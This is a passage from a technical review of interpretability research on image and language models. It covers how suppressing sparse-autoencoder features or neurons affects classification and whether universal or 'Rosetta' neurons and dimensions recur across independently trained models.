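The close match between features and classes is partly due to the dataset. When Flovik repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, more features were shared between classes. For example, one was strongly active on babies, boys and girls. Another was still mainly specific to aquarium fish. Suppressing the fish feature lowered accuracy on fish, but strong suppression also affected other classes more than it had on Imagenette. Flovik thinks a better SAE might separate the classes more cleanly.

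Training also affects how much a class depends on its dominant feature. When Flovik fine-tuned ResNet-18 on batches of 8 to 16 images, he could suppress every class almost completely. With batches of 64 to 128, some classes kept part of their accuracy however strongly he suppressed the feature.

Other classifiers spread their evidence more widely. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, suppressing any one of eight selected features never changed the predicted class. The strongest version of the test lowered the score for the correct class by only 0.098 on average. Those features describe individual patches, so many patches and features can support the same answer, whereas *SALVE* edits the final summary of the image.

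### Removing broad and narrow groups

*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026), the closest recent comparison of broad and narrow features in an image model, sorts features by how much of the picture they depend on. Ro, Choi and Kim trained SAEs on last-layer patch activations from three CLIP models. For each feature, they took two crops of the same picture, shifted by one patch, and compared the feature's activation maps where the crops overlap. A local feature, such as one for fur, stays on the same part of the object, while a global feature may jump to a different patch because the surroundings have changed slightly.

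They then removed either all the local features or all the global ones, and trained a new linear classifier on the rest. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on ImageNet.

| CLIP model | Nothing removed | Global features removed | Local features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.82% | 75.54% | 64.86% |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.82% | 81.28% | 78.30% |
| ViT-L/14, larger input pictures | 80.69% | 82.11% | 82.89% |

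Removing the global features slightly improved accuracy in all three models. Removing the local ones lowered it in two models and raised it in the third. The local features were much more important for dividing a picture into labelled regions. In ViT-B/16, removing them cut the score on this task from 25.87 to 11.65, while removing the global ones left it almost unchanged at 26.02.

There were 17,329 local features in ViT-B/16 but only 7,247 global ones. Ro and colleagues trained a new classifier each time, so the results show which information remained, not which features CLIP normally uses. Local features also aren't necessarily class-specific, since a fur feature responds to many classes. The global features were mostly active on the high-norm patches described earlier, so many of them may resemble register neurons more than detectors of a shared property.

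An experiment on a language model gave a similar result for neurons that are important on nearly all inputs. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) switched off 28 neurons, about 0.006% of the total. Performance fell by 17.8% when these were the neurons whose impact differed most between reasoning-test questions and random text, but hardly changed when they were the neurons with the highest average impact on all inputs. This agrees with Lim and colleagues' finding that removing the SAE features most active across the whole dataset had little effect on CLIP, and with the targeted losses that Kawamura and colleagues found in their audio model.

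Neurons that detect a property shared across classes seem to matter more than neurons that are active on almost everything. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing neurons that strongly preferred edges at a particular angle did more damage than removing neurons with a weak preference. Edges occur in pictures of almost any class. According to Amjad and colleagues, the damage was greatest in early layers. They also describe an earlier MNIST experiment by Meyes and colleagues, in which removing neurons for general features strongly affected overall accuracy and removing class-specific neurons affected it less. In the last layers, class-specific neurons can matter more, as they did in Ranadive and colleagues' ResNet-50.

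Which kind matters more also depends on whether we count the total damage or the damage per image that activates the neuron. In the earlier example with 50,000 images, removing the universal neuron led to 250 fewer correct answers, about six times the loss of 40 from removing the class-specific one. But if the class-specific neuron is active on only the 50 images of its class, removing it loses 0.8 correct answers per active image. If the universal neuron is active on 15,000 images, its loss per active image is about 0.017, almost 50 times smaller.

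## Do neurons shared across classes also recur across models?

Neurons shared across classes do recur across models to some extent, mainly in early layers. Every image model has a use for neurons that detect edges, colours and textures, while only some have a use for one that detects border terriers. But the neurons that reappear in independently trained models tend to be selective, and the visual content that recurs in late layers is mostly kinds of objects, not simple visual properties.

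### Matching neurons between models

The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 50 in one model does not correspond to neuron 50 in another. To find counterparts, researchers run the same inputs through both models and correlate the neurons' activations. The Pearson correlation is 1 if two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It does not depend on their scale, so activations of 0, 1 and 4 on three pictures have a correlation of 1 with activations of 0, 10 and 40.

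The label "universal neurons" for such counterparts comes from work on language models by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared five copies of GPT-2, which had the same design and training data but different random starting weights, on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron *i* in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other copies and calculated the excess correlation:

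$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here *M* is the set of other copies, *ρ* is the correlation with neuron *j* of copy *m*, and *ρ̄* is the correlation with a random mixture of neurons from one of its layers. The subtraction is necessary because the best of nearly 100,000 candidates will correlate fairly well by chance.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in the small GPT-2, hence the often-quoted range of 1–5%. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, so a different cut-off would give a different range.

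The recurring neurons activated less often than other neurons in their layers. They were usually off and occasionally very active. Most neurons with the highest activation frequencies had no close counterpart in the other copies, so always-active neurons don't seem to recur much in these models. Not all recurring neurons responded narrowly, though. Some tracked a token's position regardless of the text's content, and others responded to plurals or to a comma just before the current token. These are the closest equivalents in text to shared-property neurons.

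### Rosetta Neurons in vision models

Dravid and colleagues looked for recurring neurons, which they call Rosetta Neurons, in vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They paired a model that generates images with one that analyses them, such as OpenCLIP or DINOv2. The generator produced 50,000 pictures, spread evenly over the ImageNet classes, and the second model processed them. The team then correlated the two models' activation maps, first resampling them to a common grid if the models divided the pictures into different grids of patches.

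Two neurons in different models count as a match if each is the other's most strongly correlated counterpart. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so some matches could be weak. However, shuffling one model's activations so that they no longer corresponded to the same inputs as the other model's left only about 20 to 100 matches. Untrained networks also produced few matches, with no consistent trend as the networks got larger.

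Generated pictures could also have distorted the results, so the team matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2 on both real and generated pictures. The generated pictures yielded about 93% as many matches as the real ones, and the two sets of matches overlapped by about 0.8, where 1 means identical.

The number of recurring neurons |*R*| grew with the total number of neurons *x* according to a power law:

$$|R| = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

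An exponent below 1 means the number of recurring neurons rises while their share falls. With an exponent of 0.6, going from 40,000 to 600,000 neurons (15 times as many) gives about five times as many recurring neurons, so their share drops to about a third of what it was. Gurnee and colleagues had suspected this decline but had too few models to test it.

The trend held for models trained to match captions, to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures, and to learn from pictures alone. DINOv3 was an exception, since its count didn't rise steadily with size. Dravid and colleagues suggest this is because its training forces intermediate layers to keep some of their statistics from earlier in training.

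Across all the model sizes, recurring neurons were spread over many layers with no consistent pattern, although in one of the OpenCLIP models many were concentrated in the early layers. If recurring neurons mostly detected edges and colours, they should be concentrated in the early layers of the other models too.

### How the study judged selectivity

For the main test, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 generated pictures that most activated a neuron, with maps of where it was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all of them. They tested five groups of 100 recurring neurons and five groups of 100 other neurons at each model size. GPT-5.4's answers matched the trend described earlier. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators, larger models had recurring neurons that more often responded to a single feature and other neurons that more often responded to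 a mix of features.

GPT-5.4 was a reasonably good judge. After seeing a neuron's top 20 pictures, it had to pick out the five of ten new pictures that strongly activated the neuron. It classified 79% of the pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing it more pictures per neuron lowered the share of neurons with a single feature, as we would expect if top pictures make neurons seem to respond to fewer features than they do, but the gap between the two groups stayed about the same.

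This test doesn't measure how many classes a neuron responds to. Under GPT-5.4's instructions, a neuron can have a single feature, such as striped patterns or glossy surfaces, even if the objects differ. A neuron that responds to stripes on zebras, shirts and deckchairs would therefore pass, although it is universal by the definition used here.

The second measure was excess kurtosis, which is high if a neuron is usually close to its mean activation but occasionally far from it. It also rose with model size for recurring neurons and stayed flat or fell for the others. For a simple neuron that is either on or off, and on for a share *p* of inputs, it is

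$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6$$

A neuron that is on for 30% of inputs has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, and one that is on for 0.1% has an excess kurtosis of 995. The formula doesn't use class labels, so the second neuron would get the same value whether the inputs that activate it all came from one ImageNet class or were scattered over all 1,000. High kurtosis is therefore evidence of rare activation, not of class specificity.

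One experiment did use class labels, but in a language model. Dravid and colleagues used a recurring neuron that activated most strongly on JavaScript to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0.09 for a non-recurring neuron chosen the same way from the same layer. A recurring neuron can therefore be highly class-specific, but one hand-picked example doesn't establish how common this is.

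### Why clean neurons would recur

The proposed explanation is that models have too few neurons to give every feature its own. Dravid and colleagues rank features by importance, which combines how common, predictive and relevant to the task a feature is. They assume that the importance of the feature at rank *r* is proportional to *r*<sup>−β</sup>, with *β* above 1. Each feature's isolation score *s*<sub>r</sub> is the variance it contributes to its cleanest neuron, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron.

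Whether neurons in two models match depends on how well each neuron isolates the feature they share. If the feature has the same isolation score *s* in both models, and everything else mixed into the two neurons is unrelated, their correlation is *s* / (1 + *s*). A score of 3 gives a correlation of 0.75, and a score of 0.1 gives 0.09.

The model then divides a limited budget of isolation among the features:

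$$\max \sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

Here *w*<sub>r</sub> is importance, *N* is the number of neurons and *κ* is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean neuron cleaner brings little benefit. The best allocation is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The cut-off rank *r*<sub>0</sub> grows in proportion to *N*<sup>1/β</sup>. For example, if *β* is 2, *r*<sub>0</sub> is 100, and neurons match when their isolation is at least 3, then the 50 most important features produce recurring neurons. With four times as many neurons, *r*<sub>0</sub> rises to about 200 and the top 100 features produce recurring neurons. The number of recurring neurons doubles, their share of all neurons halves, and the feature at rank 50 becomes cleaner, with its isolation rising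 from 3 to about 15. All three changes match the measurements.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because nobody measured *β* independently. Its implied value, between about 1.4 and 2, comes from the same observed exponents that the model is supposed to explain. Dravid and colleagues reproduced the trends in simulations, but they built the simulated activations from the model's own assumptions.

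A separate theory also links clean neurons to capacity. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that each neuron encodes exactly one underlying variable if there are as many neurons as variables, activations can't be negative, training favours low activations, and the data meet some further assumptions. The proof doesn't apply when there are too few neurons, which is the case Dravid and colleagues model, so the two theories mostly complement rather than confirm each other.

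Neither theory predicts that recurring neurons will be class-specific. An edge or a colour is common and useful, so it could easily be among the most important features and have a neuron that responds only to it in every model. The capacity argument explains why a recurring neuron represents a single feature, but that feature can appear in many classes.

### Dimensions that recur

Two other studies compared dimensions instead of neurons. A dimension is a pattern of values over a set of pictures, extracted from a whole layer, and it needn't correspond to any single neuron.

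In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they calculated how similar the responses to every pair of photographs were in the layer just before the output, and explained those similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, and two photographs count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. They then paired each model's dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model and averaged the chance-corrected agreement to get a recurrence score.

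People looked at the 64 highest-weighted photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no recognisable theme in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least across models, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. Of the most recurrent dimensions, 80% represented a kind of object or concept, sometimes combined with a visual similarity. About 16% were purely visual, such as a colour or texture, and that share was nearly the same however often dimensions recurred. Model-specific dimensions are therefore "more perceptual" only when the comparison is limited to the minority that people could interpret.

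The study also comes closest to measuring class specificity. Its category consistency, *η*², is the share of a dimension's variance that comes from differences between categories instead of differences within them. It had a rank correlation of 0.63 with recurrence. But it measures whether pictures of the same category get similar weights, not how many categories get high ones:

| Pictures with a high weight (all others zero) | *η*² |
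|---|---|
| Every picture of one category | 1.00 |
| Every picture of half the categories | 1.00 |
| Plain backgrounds, as in the earlier hypothetical case | 0.22 |

A dimension for animals could therefore have perfect category consistency while covering hundreds of categories. A property that varies within categories, like a plain background, would have low consistency, and dimensions with low consistency tended to recur less. This is indirect evidence against the original guess, at least for late layers. At three earlier depths, recurring dimensions were again easier to interpret, but they were less conceptual than in the final layers.

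The choice of models may explain some of this. Many of the 162 models learned to classify objects, and the test photographs show single objects. Among 25 networks with the same design and training images but different tasks, the object classifier's dimensions recurred most and the denoising network's recurred least.

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They used principal components, which are uncorrelated mixtures of a layer's neurons, and scored each one by how well a linear regression could predict it from another network's activations. Most of the more than 200,000 components were specific to one network, but a small number recurred in networks with different starting weights, designs or tasks.

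Brain scans of eight people looking at the same pictures also predicted those few components best. Reducing a network to its ten or even five most recurrent components hardly affected its overall similarity to the brain. Mahner and colleagues found a matching pattern with recordings from macaques and with people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. Similarity to brains suggests that the recurring dimensions are useful for vision generally, but it doesn't show whether they are broad or narrow.

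Chen and Bonner found recurring components at every depth. In the late layers, the 100 most recurrent components grouped pictures into people, animals, food and sports. In untrained networks, the most recurrent components mainly reflected simple properties such as gradual changes in brightness. Simple properties can therefore recur without learning, because the networks all process the same kinds of pictures.

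### What recurrence says about class breadth

Recurrence across models isn't evidence that a neuron responds to many classes, because the recurring neurons in these studies are usually selective, and always-active neurons rarely recurred in the language models. It doesn't show that a neuron is class-specific either, since curve and stripe detectors, which aren't class-specific, can also recur.

The results for dimensions also don't necessarily apply to neurons, because a recurring dimension may be spread over hundreds of neurons in each model, none of which has a counterpart in the other models. None of the three vision studies calculated label entropy, the class selectivity index or the number of classes for individual neurons.

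Most of the data for this test already exist. Dravid and colleagues' generated pictures have ImageNet labels, with about 50 pictures per class, so anyone with the activations could calculate each matched neuron's label entropy. The comparison group should be unmatched neurons from the same layers that activate about as often, since rare activation alone can lower entropy. If the guess is right, the matched neurons should have higher entropy than this group.
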